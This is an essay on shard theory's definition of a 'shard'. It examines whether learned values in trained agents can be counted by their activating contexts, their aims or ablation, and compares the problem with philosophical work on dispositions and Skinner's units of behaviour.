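# Can Shards Be Counted? How Shard Theory Tells One Learned Value from Another

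## What is a shard, according to shard theory?

Shard theory is a research program about how trained agents, human or artificial, acquire their values. Quintin Pope, then a doctoral student at Oregon State University, and Alex Turner, then a postdoctoral researcher at the Center for Human-Compatible AI (CHAI), developed it in 2022. Their central idea is that many learned influences, called shards, shape a person's decisions, each active only in some situations, rather than one goal pursued everywhere. CHAI's short notice of the work, *The Shard Theory of Human Values* (2022), gives friendship as an example. When a friend smiles, the brain's reward centre responds, and the thoughts that led to the smile ("telling a joke") grow stronger. Over time the person develops an inclination towards the friend's company, which is stronger in some contexts than in others.

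People who use the theory speak of "the juice shard" or "the family shard" as if shards could be counted. Whether they can depends on what a shard is, and the theory's proponents have defined the word in more than one way.

### Reward, circuits and logits

Shard theory takes much of its vocabulary from machine learning. An artificial neural network turns an input, such as a picture, into an output, such as a choice of direction, by passing numbers through layers of simple units. Training changes the network's weights, which are the strengths of the connections between units. The network's activations are the numbers its units take on as it processes a particular input. A circuit is a set of connected parts that carries out a specific computation, such as detecting a curve in an image.

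When a network chooses between options, it gives each one a score, called a logit. To get probabilities, it raises the number e (about 2.72) to the power of each logit and divides each result by their total. An agent that gives a logit of 1 both to reaching for some juice and to crawling towards an adult will do each half the time. A decision influence is a change like the one that occurs when some further computation adds 2 to the logit for juice, raising the probability of reaching for it to 88 percent.

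Reinforcement learning trains an agent by trial and error. The agent acts, it may receive a reward, and the training algorithm adjusts its weights. The simplest algorithms move each weight in the direction that makes the rewarded action more probable, and move it further when the reward is larger. This strengthens the computations that led to the reward, making them more likely to run again on similar inputs.

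Credit assignment determines which computations a reward strengthens, and it can be very rough. In *Shard Theory* (2022), an early overview of the program, David Udell guesses that the brain is born with a rule that strengthens whatever ran during the last 30 seconds and was not already running before that. Such a rule also strengthens any fidgeting that began in that time. Udell expects most fidgets to lose out in the long run because they do not reliably lead to more reward, but a single reward still strengthens many computations at once.

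### The baby and the juice

Pope and Turner's main example is a baby who comes to like juice, though they call the details "highly specific mechanistic speculation". They assume that the local wiring of the cortex starts out mostly random, that the brain constantly learns to predict what it will experience next, and that it learns by reinforcement from reward circuits specified by the genome.

Suppose one of these inborn circuits responds to sugar on the tongue when the baby is hungry. One day she picks up a pouch of apple juice and sips, and the circuit fires. Credit assignment strengthens the computations that led to the sip, and after enough episodes she reflexively moves an arm towards a juice pouch when it is in the middle of her visual field. At this stage she can't yet go after juice that is behind her.

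Meanwhile, learning by prediction has been building a world model, an internal picture of her surroundings that includes things out of sight. Suppose she now represents the room as having juice behind her, and she happens to turn round. She sees the pouch, grabs it by the old reflex, and gets sugar. Credit assignment then also strengthens her tendency to turn round when she believes juice is behind her. Over many repetitions, a family of such heuristics forms around the concept of juice. This family is the juice shard. Pope and Turner call its members subshards, and the original grabbing reflex is one of them.

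Later still, the baby learns to make crude plans. By then it has other shards, perhaps one for playing with friendly adults, and if it kept turning between the juice and the adult, it would get neither. Training tends to remove this dithering, so conflicting shards have to produce one coherent plan. Pope and Turner describe this process as bidding. When the juice shard is active, it makes the agent more likely to adopt plans that the world model predicts will end in drinking juice, and perhaps less likely to adopt others. Bidding is a loose metaphor. Lawrence Chan, an alignment researcher outside Pope and Turner's team who summarised the theory in December 2022, pointed out that its proponents had not specified what form the bids take, how much weight each shard has, or how the bids combine into an action.

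The bids are for juice, not for the firing of the baby's sugar circuit, because the computations that credit assignment strengthened used the concept of a juice pouch, and none of them used a prediction about the reward circuit. If she still has the juice shard as an adult, it gives her some reason to refuse a wire in the brain that stimulates the circuit directly, since she would drink less juice with the wire.

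The "context" of a shard is the situation as the agent represents it, including the agent's own thoughts. This is because signals from other parts of the brain determine whether a circuit fires. The baby turns because she represents juice as being behind her, whether or not there is any.

Shards also activate to different degrees. Pope and Turner use this to explain why most people would ruin their shoes to save a child drowning in front of them, while few send the price of the shoes to save a child far away. In their account, the relevant shard formed mostly in face-to-face dealings with children. It activates strongly when a person sees a child in trouble, less when they merely know about the child, and less still when they know only that people are suffering somewhere. Anyone listing the shards active at a given moment must therefore decide how strongly a shard has to be activated to count.

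### Three wordings

Three short definitions from 2022 look nearly interchangeable.

- Udell, in August: "contextually activated computations that steer behavior".
- Pope and Turner, in September: "contextually activated computations which are downstream of similar historical reinforcement events".
- Chan, in December: "contextually activated decision influences".

Pope and Turner's wording contains two conditions. The context condition is that some situations activate the computation and others do not. The history condition is that the computation descends from similar past reinforcement events. Chan's short wording has only the context condition and makes the influence on decisions explicit. So does Udell's, although he first explains how reinforcement produces these computations but leaves this history out of the definition. Chan's fuller statement adds that shards are downstream of historical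 reinforcement events, but omits the word "similar".

The two wordings classify some cases differently. A newborn turns its head towards a touch on the cheek. This is clearly a contextual influence on behaviour, so it is a shard under the short wording, but not under Pope and Turner's, because no reinforcement event produced it. Values that people pick up by imitation are harder to classify. Pope and Turner acknowledge that imitation happens but leave it out of their account, so it is unclear from the definition alone whether these values are shards in their full sense.

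The history condition also lets the theory rule out some proposed shards. Pope and Turner invent the claim that people become timid around tall sunflowers and try to explain it. They can think of reinforcement events that would make people enjoy sunflowers but none that would make people timid around them, so they conclude that there is no sunflower-timidity shard. With the context condition alone, one could posit such a shard as easily as any other.

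More important for counting, reinforcement history groups subshards into shards. Pope and Turner write that shards are "just collections of subshards", and in 2022 Turner understood "family shard" as an abstraction, a name for a mixed set of subshards with similar reinforcement histories. One of them might steer towards futures in which the family is happy, another towards making one's mother proud. By and large, he thought, the subshards of one shard do not all steer towards the same kind of future. On this view, the family shard is one shard because its subshards share a history rather than an aim, which is surprising for something that is supposed to be a value. The short wording leaves out that history, so only the contexts remain to tell one shard from another.

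It is also not obvious how similar the histories need to be. The 2025 post *Operationalizing the definition of a shard*, written by an outsider, tries to turn Pope and Turner's sentence into something a programmer could run, but admits uncertainty about when two reinforcement events count as similar.

Udell describes the structure of shards a little differently. He calls a single simple circuit, such as one for reaching towards visible red disks (lollipops, in his example), a subshard, and says a typical shard is a chain of many subshards. He adds that shards can share the circuits that detect features of the world or have their own. Shards that share detectors overlap, so dividing a network into shards need not divide it into separate pieces.

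### Subagents and utility functions

Shard theory is partly a reaction against the idea that a rational agent maximises a utility function, a single scale that ranks every possible outcome and stays the same across situations. Pope and Turner object that a utility function grades options, while shards push for and against them differently in different contexts. They give the example of a shopper who avoids the sweets aisle to avoid temptation. Someone maximising a fixed mixture of sweetness, health and leisure would either buy the sweets or not, and would have no reason to avoid the aisle. The detour makes sense if the sight of sweets strongly activates a sweets shard, because the shards active beforehand can steer the shopper away from a situation in which the sweets shard would win.

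Udell is more conciliatory. He thinks of shards as "what utility functions look like for bounded trained agents", with each shard contributing a term to a combined utility function. If the shards could negotiate perfectly, the agent would behave roughly as if it were maximising that combined function.

Shard theory also differs from models that divide the mind into subagents, each rationally pursuing its own goals. Pope and Turner deny that shards are discrete subagents with their own world models, and they estimate that most shards are optimisers only to the extent that a bacterium or a thermostat is. Chan similarly says that a shard by default carries out strategies learned through reinforcement, without planning or searching itself. Chan adds that all shards are learned, whereas subagent models often allow for inborn desires.

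The contrast between shards and subagents seems to hold for the simplest shards and fade for the most sophisticated ones. Pope and Turner's shards range from if-then reflexes to reflective shards that can plan, using the world model to steer the future. Udell's largest shards are clever enough to bargain with each other. He imagines someone who turns down the best law school because going there would feed an egoistic streak, and he explains this as the other shards using their combined influence while they still have it. This resembles a parliament of subagents. Some subagent models also include parts that lie dormant most of the time or only run habits. Anyone who counts a baby's grabbing reflex and a lifelong concern for one's family as one shard each would need a reason to treat them as units of the same kind.

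Pope and Turner deliberately define a value broadly, as a contextual influence on decision-making. They concede that most people would not list doughnuts among their values, so they prefer the term "donut shard". In November 2022, Jacy Reese Anthis tried to separate the program's question from its theory. He called this definition unintuitively broad and thought that making it more precise would be an important part of building the theory. He also thought that Pope and Turner's essay would lose very little if "shard" were replaced throughout with "value", in the dictionary sense.

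On the AI safety podcast AXRP in June 2023, Pope located human values in the kinds of plan that occur to people and in their preferences between plans. The host, Daniel Filan, observed that many things shape which plans occur to someone, including what is easy and what the person has done before, and asked whether the ones that have to do with values differ structurally from the rest. "Sort of," said Pope, and named two factors: whether other people endorse the tendency, and whether the person endorses it on reflection. Both may well matter to what we call a value, but one could not find either by inspecting the computation alone.

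### No definition and no procedure

Chan concluded in December 2022 that "there currently isn't a super precise definition of a shard", nor a procedure for identifying an agent's shards from a description of the agent. He called this an active area of research. He also said he was unsure how he would identify the shards in a neural network, or even in himself.

Neither Pope nor Turner appears to have supplied a formal definition since. Turner wrote in 2023 that his experiments on a maze-solving network had brought him some way towards a more mechanistic definition of a "shard-based agent". He later explained that he had burned out on the theory before getting past the introductory material, and had decided to get results empirically. LessWrong's *Shard Theory* index lists more than fifty posts as of January 2026, and Pope and Turner don't announce a formal definition in any of theirs. The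 index still describes shards as "contextually activated, behavior-steering computations", which is nearly identical to Udell's wording from 2022. In the 2025 attempt at a runnable definition, the author had to choose what would count as a computation and as similar reinforcement, and called the choices "somewhat-arbitrary".

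## Can the contexts that activate shards tell one shard from another?

On April Fools' Day 2023, Turner posted *Definitive confirmation of shard theory*. He wrote that while downloading a language model called gpt-neox-20b, he had noticed that it has "exactly forty-six" shards.

The model exists. Black, Biderman and colleagues (2022) had introduced it a year earlier in *GPT-NeoX-20B*, as a text-predicting network with 20 billion weights that anyone could download. The number also exists in a sense, because the model's files are numbered. A network of that size is awkward to handle as a single file, so software usually splits the weights across several files, which programmers happen to call shards. On the website of Hugging Face, a company that hosts models, the sixth file of gpt-neox-20b is *model-00006-of-00046.safetensors* and takes up 910 megabytes.

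Where those files end depends on a size limit that somebody chose. Hugging Face's *Instantiating a big model*, a guide to an older version of the company's software, gives a default limit of 10 gigabytes per file, which the user can change. In its example, BERT, a language model of about 433 megabytes, fits in one file under the default but takes three under a limit of 200 megabytes. Hugging Face's current guide, *Loading models*, gives a default of 50 gigabytes. If the other files of gpt-neox-20b are about as large as the sixth, all 46 total about 42 gigabytes. The whole network would then fit in one file under the current default, and Turner would have had only one shard to announce. A different 20-billion-weight model of the same type, *gpt-neoxt-20b-v10*, is split into five files.

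One reader joked that human DNA has 46 shards as well. But chromosomes are separate molecules, and nobody's settings affect how many there are. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on boundaries gives the examples of Wyoming's border, which follows no physical break in the land, and a mountain, which is a real feature whose edges are hard to trace. The boundaries between the files are like Wyoming's border, exact because someone drew them. Shards in Turner's sense, if they have edges at all, are presumably more like the mountain.

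Turner also had the language model GPT-4 "identify" some of the 46. It produced a "Procrastination Shard", which makes the model recommend one more LessWrong post before doing anything useful, and several similar ones. GPT-4 easily named shards that didn't exist, so a plausible list of named shards is weak evidence that a network contains them.

In 2022, a reader of Pope and Turner's essay seriously asked for the kind of facts that Turner later pretended to have. The reader assumed that a shard is a group of neurons and wanted someone to map these groups. The reader also asked how many neurons a shard contains, whether that number stays the same, how often the neurons fire together, and whether training ever moves a neuron to another shard. The reader expected the answers to depend on a mathematical description of shards, which seems right, but they depend first on where the boundaries between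 shards lie. Many neurons fire when the baby sees juice, and nobody can count the ones in her juice shard without knowing which of them belong to it. A neuron also can't move from one shard to another unless there are two shards and each remains the same shard during the move.

### The context criterion

The short definition of a shard is a contextually activated influence on decisions. This suggests the simple rule that A and B are the same shard if and only if the same contexts activate them.

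Let A(c) and B(c) be how strongly context c activates computations A and B, and let a computation count as active when its activation is above a chosen cut-off t. Then A and B are one shard when, for every context c, A(c) is above t if and only if B(c) is.

Neither Pope nor Turner proposes this rule. The short definition leaves out the history of reinforcement, so this rule is what remains for telling shards apart, and it fits the way people talk about them. On AXRP, Pope compares shards to "little classifiers" that detect particular situations. He also describes a maze-solving agent with two influences on its decisions. One takes it to the cheese when there is cheese nearby, and the other takes it towards the top right of its region when there isn't. Each influence has its own context, so the rule would naturally count two shards.

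Mathematicians use a similar rule for sets, which are the same if and only if they have the same members. That rule works because it is already clear what the candidate sets are and what belongs to each. For shards, someone has to decide which contexts count as the same, how much activation counts as active, and how to pick out the candidates A and B. The examples below use invented numbers to show how much depends on these decisions.

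### Similar contexts do not form groups

The exact same context rarely recurs. The baby sees the pouch from a slightly different angle each time, and her context includes whatever she is thinking. Her grabbing reflex works when the juice is in front of her, and her turning heuristic works when it is behind her. Under a literal reading of the criterion, these are two shards, but Pope and Turner call them subshards of one. The criterion gives a single juice shard only if sufficiently similar contexts are treated as the same.

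But similarity does not sort contexts into groups. For example, apple juice, a half-and-half mix of juice and water, and plain water could sit at 0, 1 and 2 on a line, with two contexts counted as similar if they are at most 1 apart. The juice is then similar to the mix, and the mix is similar to the water, but the juice is not similar to the water.

Now suppose the agent has three computations, A active only at 0, B only at 1 and C only at 2. If similar contexts count as the same, A and B are the same shard, and so are B and C, but A and C are different shards. This can't be right, since if A is B and B is C, then A is C.

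There are several ways out:

- Link all contexts that a chain of small steps connects. A, B and C become one shard. So does a row of a thousand computations, each active one step further along, with apple juice at one end and cough medicine at the other.
- Cut the line into sections. Both {0, 1} with {2} and {0} with {1, 2} respect the limit, and they put B in different shards. The contexts themselves favour neither.
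- Let the groups overlap, as {0, 1} and {1, 2}. Udell already allows shards to share circuits, so this is not foreign to the theory. But B now belongs to two shards at once, and anyone who adds up the computations shard by shard will count it twice.

The difficulty goes away when contexts come in clumps. If the agent only ever meets contexts at 0, 1, 10 and 11, then every limit from 1 to just under 9 gives the same two groups. Only an odd choice of limit would change the count, which is about as much as one can reasonably ask. But the count still depends on the agent's surroundings. If an agent with exactly the same weights were in a world that also had contexts at 2 through 9, a limit of 1 would put all the contexts in one group.

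### The cut-off sets the count

Shards activate by degrees, as the case of the near and distant children showed. Suppose an observer can measure only the baby's total pull towards a drink, and watches how it varies as the container changes gradually from a pouch, at 0, to a cup, at 1. Two computations produce the pull. One responds most to pouches and the other to cups, and each has a bell-shaped activation:

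exp(−(x − m)² / 2w²)

Here x is the context, m is the centre of the bell (0 or 1) and w is its width, which is 0.4 for both. Each bell has a height of 1. At the centre of either bell, the other adds about 0.04, for a total of about 1.04. Midway between the centres, each bell contributes 0.46, for a total of about 0.92.

The observer finds two active regions with a gap between them at a cut-off of 0.95, one region at 0.90, and none at 1.10, even though the baby is the same in each case. It is hard to see why any one of these cut-offs would be correct, because a pull of 0.92 affects her choice in the same way as a pull of 1.04, only slightly less.

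If the cut-off is zero, the two computations count as one shard, because a bell curve never quite reaches zero and so every context activates both. Zero might otherwise seem a principled cut-off, since any pull above zero makes some difference to what she does.

Another idea is to count peaks instead of using a cut-off. This gives the right answer for the pouch and the cup, but only because the bells are narrow. If the centres are a distance D apart and each bell has width w, the curvature of the total at the midpoint has the same sign as (D/2)² − w², so there is a dip when w is less than D/2 and a single hump when it is more. Widening both bells to 0.6 gives a total of about 1.41 at the midpoint and 1.25 at the centres, so two computations now produce one peak. Conversely, a single computation that receives signals from both a pouch detector and a cup detector may well have two peaks.

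An observer who could record each computation separately could easily tell the two bells apart at any width. But an exact comparison is too fine, because it would also separate two computations whose centres were a thousandth of a unit apart. Any tolerance for such small differences would again create chains of similar contexts.

At least one of the people developing shard theory did not expect a clean list of shards. In an early comment, this developer wrote that a trained system has something like a continuous distribution over possible internal parts, rather than a finite set of them, and that shards are the dense regions of this distribution. On this view, counting shards would be like counting mountains. We can be sure that a mountain exists, but whether a ridge with two summits is one mountain or two depends on how deep a dip we require between them.

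### Several lists of shards for one set of choices

In the examples so far, the agent was assumed to contain two or three computations, and the question was whether an observer would count them correctly. An observer who sees only the agent's behavior must also work out what the computations are.

Suppose the agent simply adds up what its shards contribute to each logit. The observer studies three contexts: the baby sees juice, she believes there is juice behind her, and she merely thinks of juice. Her pulls towards juice in these contexts are 3, 2 and 1. If her only alternative is the friendly adult, with a logit of 0, she goes for the juice 95, 88 and 73 percent of the time. At least four lists of shards would produce this behaviour:

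- one shard with pulls (3, 2, 1);
- a shard with (3, 1, 0) and another with (0, 1, 1);
- a shard with (2, 2, 0) and another with (1, 0, 1);
- a separate shard for each context, with (3, 0, 0), (0, 2, 0) and (0, 0, 1).

The context criterion doesn't determine which list is correct. Within each list, no two shards are active in the same contexts, so every list meets the criterion, and the baby could have one, two or three juice shards. Even with only whole numbers and no negative pulls, there are eleven ways to divide (3, 2, 1) between two shards. With fractions, there is no limit. Pope and Turner also think a shard may bid against plans, which would allow combinations such as (5, 2, 1) with (−2, 0, 0).

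Observing the baby in more contexts doesn't help, because each new context only adds a number to every list, and one can split that number between shards in as many ways as the others.

Pope himself makes this kind of argument against utility functions. He points out on AXRP that one can describe anything, even a brick, as maximising some utility function. Researchers can also replace a neural network with an optimiser that has an explicit objective and exactly the same outputs. He says they would learn no more about the network's preferences from this objective than from its weights. If it is this easy to fit behaviour perfectly with a utility function, it is also easy with a list of shards. Someone who infers two shards from an agent's behaviour needs a further reason to believe in those two rather than one of the other ten pairs.

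One natural reason is simplicity, which favours the shortest list that fits. Computer scientists have a similar result for finite automata, which are idealised machines with a fixed number of states and rules for moving between them. Among deterministic automata (those whose next state is never in doubt) that behave identically, the smallest is unique apart from the names of its states. The shortest list of shards is also unique, but it is useless because the definition allows a single shard to have any pattern of pulls, so the list always contains just one shard. A proponent would have to limit how complicated a shard may be, and that limit would then determine the number of shards.

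Looking inside the agent should tell shards apart better than watching it from outside, but dividing up a real network raises a similar problem. The developer who described shards as dense regions gave the example of a three-layer network, which can be treated as one agent or as three agents that pass messages to each other. The choice makes no difference to how the network learns.

### Shards that are always active

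Shard theorists expect some shards to become agentic. In Chan's summary, such a shard has a specific goal that it pursues strategically in all contexts, and shards like this eventually control the agent. An agent might have two of these shards, one for drinking juice and one for keeping its family safe. Every context would activate both, so by the context criterion they would be one shard, even when the plan that would bring the most juice would endanger the family.

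This result is awkward because some of the theory's more interesting predictions are about how such shards interact. Chan thinks a trained agent probably becomes more coherent over time, but he isn't sure how. It might look like a power grab, or more like shards merging and reconciling. To find out which, one would need to identify two shards before the change and tell whether there were still two afterwards. If the criterion is correct, two fully agentic shards already count as one, however they interact, so they could not bargain with each other as Udell describes.

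Comparing degrees of activation would probably reveal some difference between the juice shard and the family shard. A defender of the criterion could say that no shard is equally active everywhere, since the desire for juice presumably fades after a large glass of it. But this difference doesn't seem to be why there are two shards. If their activations happened to match exactly, there would still be one shard for juice and another for the family.

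Shards that are active in only some contexts can also coincide. Someone who only eats cake at parties with friends will have a cake shard and a friendship shard that are active on the same occasions. A defender of the criterion can separate these two by including contexts the person could meet but hasn't, such as having cake alone in the kitchen. But this doesn't separate shards that are active in every possible context, so the criterion needs something other than contexts to tell those apart.

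### One shard in two contexts

The criterion also has to cover the opposite case, in which one shard seems to be active in two quite different contexts. Filan asked Pope about this on AXRP.

Pope distinguished coming up with plans from judging them, and said that shards can be active in either. Filan asked whether this was true of any given shard or only of shards in general. Pope declined to say, because an opinion on this would be "overstepping my epistemic grounding". He suggested that some shards might specialise in generating plans and others in judging them, that there might be "different versions of the same underlying shard", or that the shards might divide cleanly between the two activities. He saw no basis for preferring any of these descriptions.

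Different accounts of how shards divide between kinds of thinking do not all give the same count. Suppose a woman's liking for apples affects both which lunches she thinks of and which one she picks. If each shard works in only one of these activities, she has two apple shards. If she has two versions of one underlying shard, she has one or two, depending on whether versions count separately. Pope was right to be cautious, but he was cautious about a rather basic question, whether the same shard can operate in two kinds of thinking.

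He preferred to talk about concrete cases, and there he moved from single shards to "populations" of them. Choosing food from a list activates one population, mostly quick influences that are close to the senses. Philosophical reflection activates a different, more introspective population. This wording is useful because one can describe how the two populations differ overall without deciding where any one shard ends.

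Pope thought it very unlikely that people's food preferences involve computing whether they want to be the sort of person who likes apples. Filan replied that he is a vegan and does sometimes rule out the meat on a menu for that reason. Pope suggested that people have a learned preference for symmetry in their beliefs, which can extend their moral concern to animals. This may explain how Filan became a vegan, but it leaves open how many shards are involved. One shard may be active both when he thinks about ethics and when he orders dinner, or his thinking may have created a second shard, a simple habit of skipping the meat dishes. To settle this with the context criterion, someone would first have to know whether one computation or two were running, which the criterion was supposed to help find out.

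Later in the interview, Pope says that one should not view goals as "binding" to the level of a model or a brain region. He would describe people and models as moving from one goal to another depending on what they perceive or think, and he compares this to a finite automaton. He says his own goal at that moment was to explain himself well and not look stupid. A finite automaton has a definite number of states, but each state here is the pursuit of a goal, and several shards could be active during one.

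### Adding what a shard steers towards

A simple fix is to add the shard's aim to the criterion. A and B are then one shard if and only if the same contexts activate them and they steer the agent towards the same thing.

Telling shards apart by what they pull towards separates the juice shard from the family shard, even if both are constantly active. It also separates cake from friendship without relying on the case of someone eating cake alone in the kitchen. It can't decide between the lists for (3, 2, 1), because every shard on every list pulls towards juice. It also leaves the problem of chains of similar things. Apple juice is much like other juice, and juice is much like other sweet drinks, so "the same thing" needs a limit just as "the same context" did.

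The aim of a simple shard may also be unclear. The baby's grabbing reflex moves her arm towards a pouch of sugary juice, and the pouch, the juice and the sugar have been present every time. An empty pouch or juice in an unfamiliar bottle would help to distinguish them. But if she has never encountered these cases, the reflex may not have an aim precise enough to single out one of the three.

The repair creates another problem for anyone who accepts Turner's account of the family shard, whose subshards share a history but not an aim. If a shard needs a single aim, these subshards are separate shards, and "the family shard" no longer names one shard. That may be acceptable, since most people would expect the parts of a single value to have roughly the same object.

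### Removing one part and watching the rest

The other repair is to intervene. Count A and B as separate shards if an experimenter can ablate either one and leave the influence of the other as it was. This makes a difference to the baby's juice shards, as one can see by removing the first shard on each list:

| Shards that produce (3, 2, 1) | Pulls left after removing the first |
|---|---|
| (3, 2, 1) | (0, 0, 0) |
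| (3, 1, 0) and (0, 1, 1) | (0, 1, 1) |
| (2, 2, 0) and (1, 0, 1) | (1, 0, 1) |
| (3, 0, 0), (0, 2, 0) and (0, 0, 1) | (0, 2, 1) |

Ablation gives a different result for each of four agents that no one could tell apart by watching them. It also separates shards that are always active. For example, an agent that loses its juice shard still protects its family. Ablation is the more powerful of the two repairs, and experimenters can perform it on artificial networks.

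The experimenter still has to decide what to remove, however. Suppose there is only one juice shard, and the experimenter weakens its connections until it has half its former strength. The remaining pulls are (1.5, 1, 0.5). These numbers alone are consistent with the baby having had two juice shards, each with half the pull, though nobody would conclude that it did. Subshards cause a more serious problem. Because one can change them separately, ablation distinguishes the grabbing reflex from the turning heuristic as readily as it distinguishes juice from family. It can show that two parts are separable, but not whether they are two shards or two subshards of one shard.

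The table also assumes that pulls add up, which they may not in a real network. If two circuits each produce a pull of 3 towards juice, and the network uses whichever pull is larger, removing either circuit leaves the pull at 3, but removing both reduces it to 0. An experimenter who removed one circuit at a time would conclude that neither did anything. Pope gives some reason to expect this kind of redundancy. He notes on AXRP that swapping neighbouring layers in the middle of a deep network usually does little damage, and he suspects that such networks work rather like ensembles, with many partly independent pathways contributing to the same output.

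Shared parts can lead to the opposite mistake, counting two shards as one. If a shard for drinking juice and a shard for offering it to guests both depend on the same juice detector, an experimenter who removes the detector will disable both and may conclude that they are a single shard. Turner guessed, in reply to a reader, that even advanced shards would not have private world models that they could consult in isolation from other shards. If he is right, sharing on this scale is likely. The experimenter could remove only the parts that belong to one shard, but she would already have to know which parts those are.

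## How have philosophers and psychologists counted dispositions and habits?

Shard theorists describe a shard by what activates it and what it then makes the agent more likely to do. Philosophers describe dispositions in much the same way. A disposition is a property that a thing has even when it isn't showing it. For example, a glass in a cupboard is fragile because it would break if someone dropped it. Psychologists who studied habits also started from a stimulus and a response. Both groups had to decide when several triggers belong to one disposition or habit, and the triggers alone have rarely been enough to decide this. The more useful counts were also based on a shared cause, on what the behaviour achieves, or on some regularity that an experiment could reveal.

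### One disposition with many triggers

In *The Concept of Mind*, the philosopher Ryle (1949) calls brittleness and a smoking habit "single-track" dispositions because they show themselves in nearly the same way every time. Brittle things shatter when struck, and smokers fill, light and draw on their pipes. Hardness shows itself in several ways. A hard object resists deformation, makes a sharp sound when struck, hurts anyone who bumps into it, and makes a ball bounce off. Ryle thought that the more interesting human dispositions are like hardness. Jane Austen had to show her heroine's pride in a thousand situations because that pride isn't just one reaction to one kind of situation. Later philosophers call such dispositions multi-track.

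Ryle doesn't think that the heroine has a thousand prides, but he gives no rule for what makes them one. He relies on readers to know which behaviours belong together. One of his examples is a skater who insists that the ice will hold but keeps to the edge and calls his children away from the middle. We group these actions because they are what someone with doubts about the ice would do. People probably count the baby's turning and grabbing as one juice shard for the same reason. This works well enough in conversation, but it depends on already having the idea of wanting juice.

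Even fragility has many tracks, according to Vetter (2013) in *Multi-track dispositions*. A fragile glass may break because a spoon hits it, because it falls on the floor or because a soprano sings at it. For Vetter, a disposition is single-track only if one if-then statement is true of everything that has the disposition and covers every occasion on which the disposition shows itself. "If a hammer hit it, it would break" doesn't cover the soprano. A statement that the object would break if any one of a full list of causes occurred would cover every case, but it is false of a fragile vase that would survive one of those causes, such as a change of temperature.

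It doesn't help to consider only one kind of trigger. Suppose that in some conversation a vase counts as fragile if the smallest blow that would break it is between 0.1 and 10 newtons (a newton is roughly the weight of a small apple). Vetter imagines a vase called Ming that breaks at 5 newtons or more. Now try to describe the fragility of all these vases with one statement, "it would break if struck with at least so many newtons":

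- At 0.1 newtons, the statement is false of Ming, which survives a blow of 2.
- At 10 newtons, it is true of all the fragile vases. But if a blow of 8 breaks Ming, the statement doesn't cover this breakage, which is surely a display of Ming's fragility.
- At 5 newtons, it suits Ming, but it is false of a slightly sturdier vase and misses some breakages of a more delicate one.

Vetter concludes that describing ordinary fragility takes infinitely many if-then statements, because force comes in infinitely many degrees. A single statement is enough only for something as contrived as the disposition to break if struck with exactly 8.35 newtons.

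Whether fragility is also infinitely many dispositions depends on what those statements describe. Many philosophers think they describe the nature of a disposition. If they are right, the contrived dispositions are the simple ones, and fragility is a compound of them. Vetter attributes to the philosopher Alexander Bird a version of this view in which fragility is real but single-track dispositions are more basic. Brian Ellis, as she reads him, goes further and treats "fragile" as only an umbrella term for a group of single-track dispositions. The best argument for counting many is that simple things are more basic than the compounds made from them. Counting many also distinguishes dispositions that need not occur together, since two vases might respond identically to blows but differently to heat.

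Vetter's best argument for counting one disposition rather than many comes from physics. An electric charge exerts a force on other charges at every distance, and Coulomb's law gives the strength of that force with a single formula. If the basic dispositions were things like repelling an electron at exactly 5.3 × 10⁻¹¹ metres, it would be a mystery why infinitely many of them fit the same formula. She adds that a complicated description doesn't make a property complicated. For example, green is no less simple because it can be defined as a combination of artificial colours that change at some date.

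The argument from physics is convincing for charge because physicists have found the law. It is weaker for the baby whose pulls towards juice in three contexts were 3, 2 and 1. For any three numbers, there is a formula that fits them, so finding one for these would not be evidence that a single shard produced them. To argue as Vetter does, a shard theorist would need a simple rule that also predicted the pulls in new contexts.

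Vetter's own solution is to leave triggers out. For her, a fragile thing is one that can break easily, and she tells dispositions apart only by their manifestations, meaning what happens when they are exercised. The spoon and the soprano therefore reveal the same disposition, because the glass breaks either way. This view is almost the reverse of the context criterion. According to a handout by the Oxford project Metaphysics of Entanglement, she keeps this view in her later book *Potentiality*.

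Vetter's rule works better for fragility than for pride, because fragile things all break, whereas there is no one thing that proud people all do. Like the criterion that adds an aim, it would presumably divide the family shard. The baby's grabbing and turning count as one disposition if the manifestation is described as getting juice, and as two if it is described as a movement of the body.

A reply, *Vetter on multi-track dispositions* (2025), makes the related objection that Vetter never explains when two apparently unrelated dispositions are tracks of the same one. It calls the consequences for her account devastating. A natural solution is to look for a shared causal basis, the physical structure that produces the behaviour. If the same bonds between atoms make a stone resist a knife and ring when struck, there is some reason to treat both as tracks of its hardness. But this test can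 also group dispositions that seem separate. The free electrons in copper carry both heat and electricity, and few people would call conducting heat and conducting electricity one disposition. We would need to know how much of the cause two tracks must share, and the same problem arises for shards that use the same juice detector.

### Skinner's natural lines of fracture

Behaviourists, the psychologists who explained behaviour by conditioning and avoided talk of inner goals, faced the counting problem early. In the shard theory literature, the AI researcher Beren Millidge remarked that much of shard theory, and of the kind of reinforcement learning behind it, seems to be "people reinventing behaviourism", except that they now program agents for which behaviourism is true. In behaviourist theory, an animal does what past rewards have strengthened, like the baby with her juice.

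In a 1935 paper, *The Generic Nature of the Concepts of Stimulus and Response*, the American psychologist B. F. Skinner considered how to divide behaviour into units. He held that behaviour breaks along "natural lines of fracture" and denied that analysing it is "an act of arbitrary subdividing" (quoted in B. F. Skinner Foundation, 2024). He repeated the argument at length in his 1938 book *The Behavior of Organisms* (B. F. Skinner Foundation, 2016).

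An animal never does exactly the same thing twice, so a complete description of one movement fits only that movement and can't be used to predict the next. Skinner wrote decades later that a reflex "was not something that could be observed on a given occasion" (B. F. Skinner Foundation, *Recent Issues. Chapter 12*, 2019). It is a relation between a class of stimuli and a class of responses, and someone has to find the right classes.

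Some classes of response are obviously bad, such as all responses that move the animal's centre of gravity north, which would group unrelated activities. Bending a limb is a better class, because a few kinds of stimulus reliably produce it. But bending the limb in one particular direction also has its own stimuli, on a smaller area of the body, and both the response and the stimulus can be narrowed further. The link between stimulus and response therefore allows a series of possible units, from broad to very narrow, and gives no reason to stop at any of them.

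Skinner chose which properties define a response by looking at how the response's strength changes over time. Suppose that a rat has learned to press a lever for food and the food stops. The rat gradually presses less often, which psychologists call extinction. In successive ten-minute periods, to use invented numbers, it presses 40, 30, 22, 16 and 12 times. If the experimenter counts only presses with the left paw, the numbers might be 17, 18, 8, 10 and 4. The decline is more regular when all presses are counted, because the choice of paw has little to do with how quickly pressing dies out. Including unrelated movements would also make the decline less regular. Skinner concluded that the experiment uniquely determines the properties that define "pressing the lever", since requiring either more or fewer of them makes the results less orderly.

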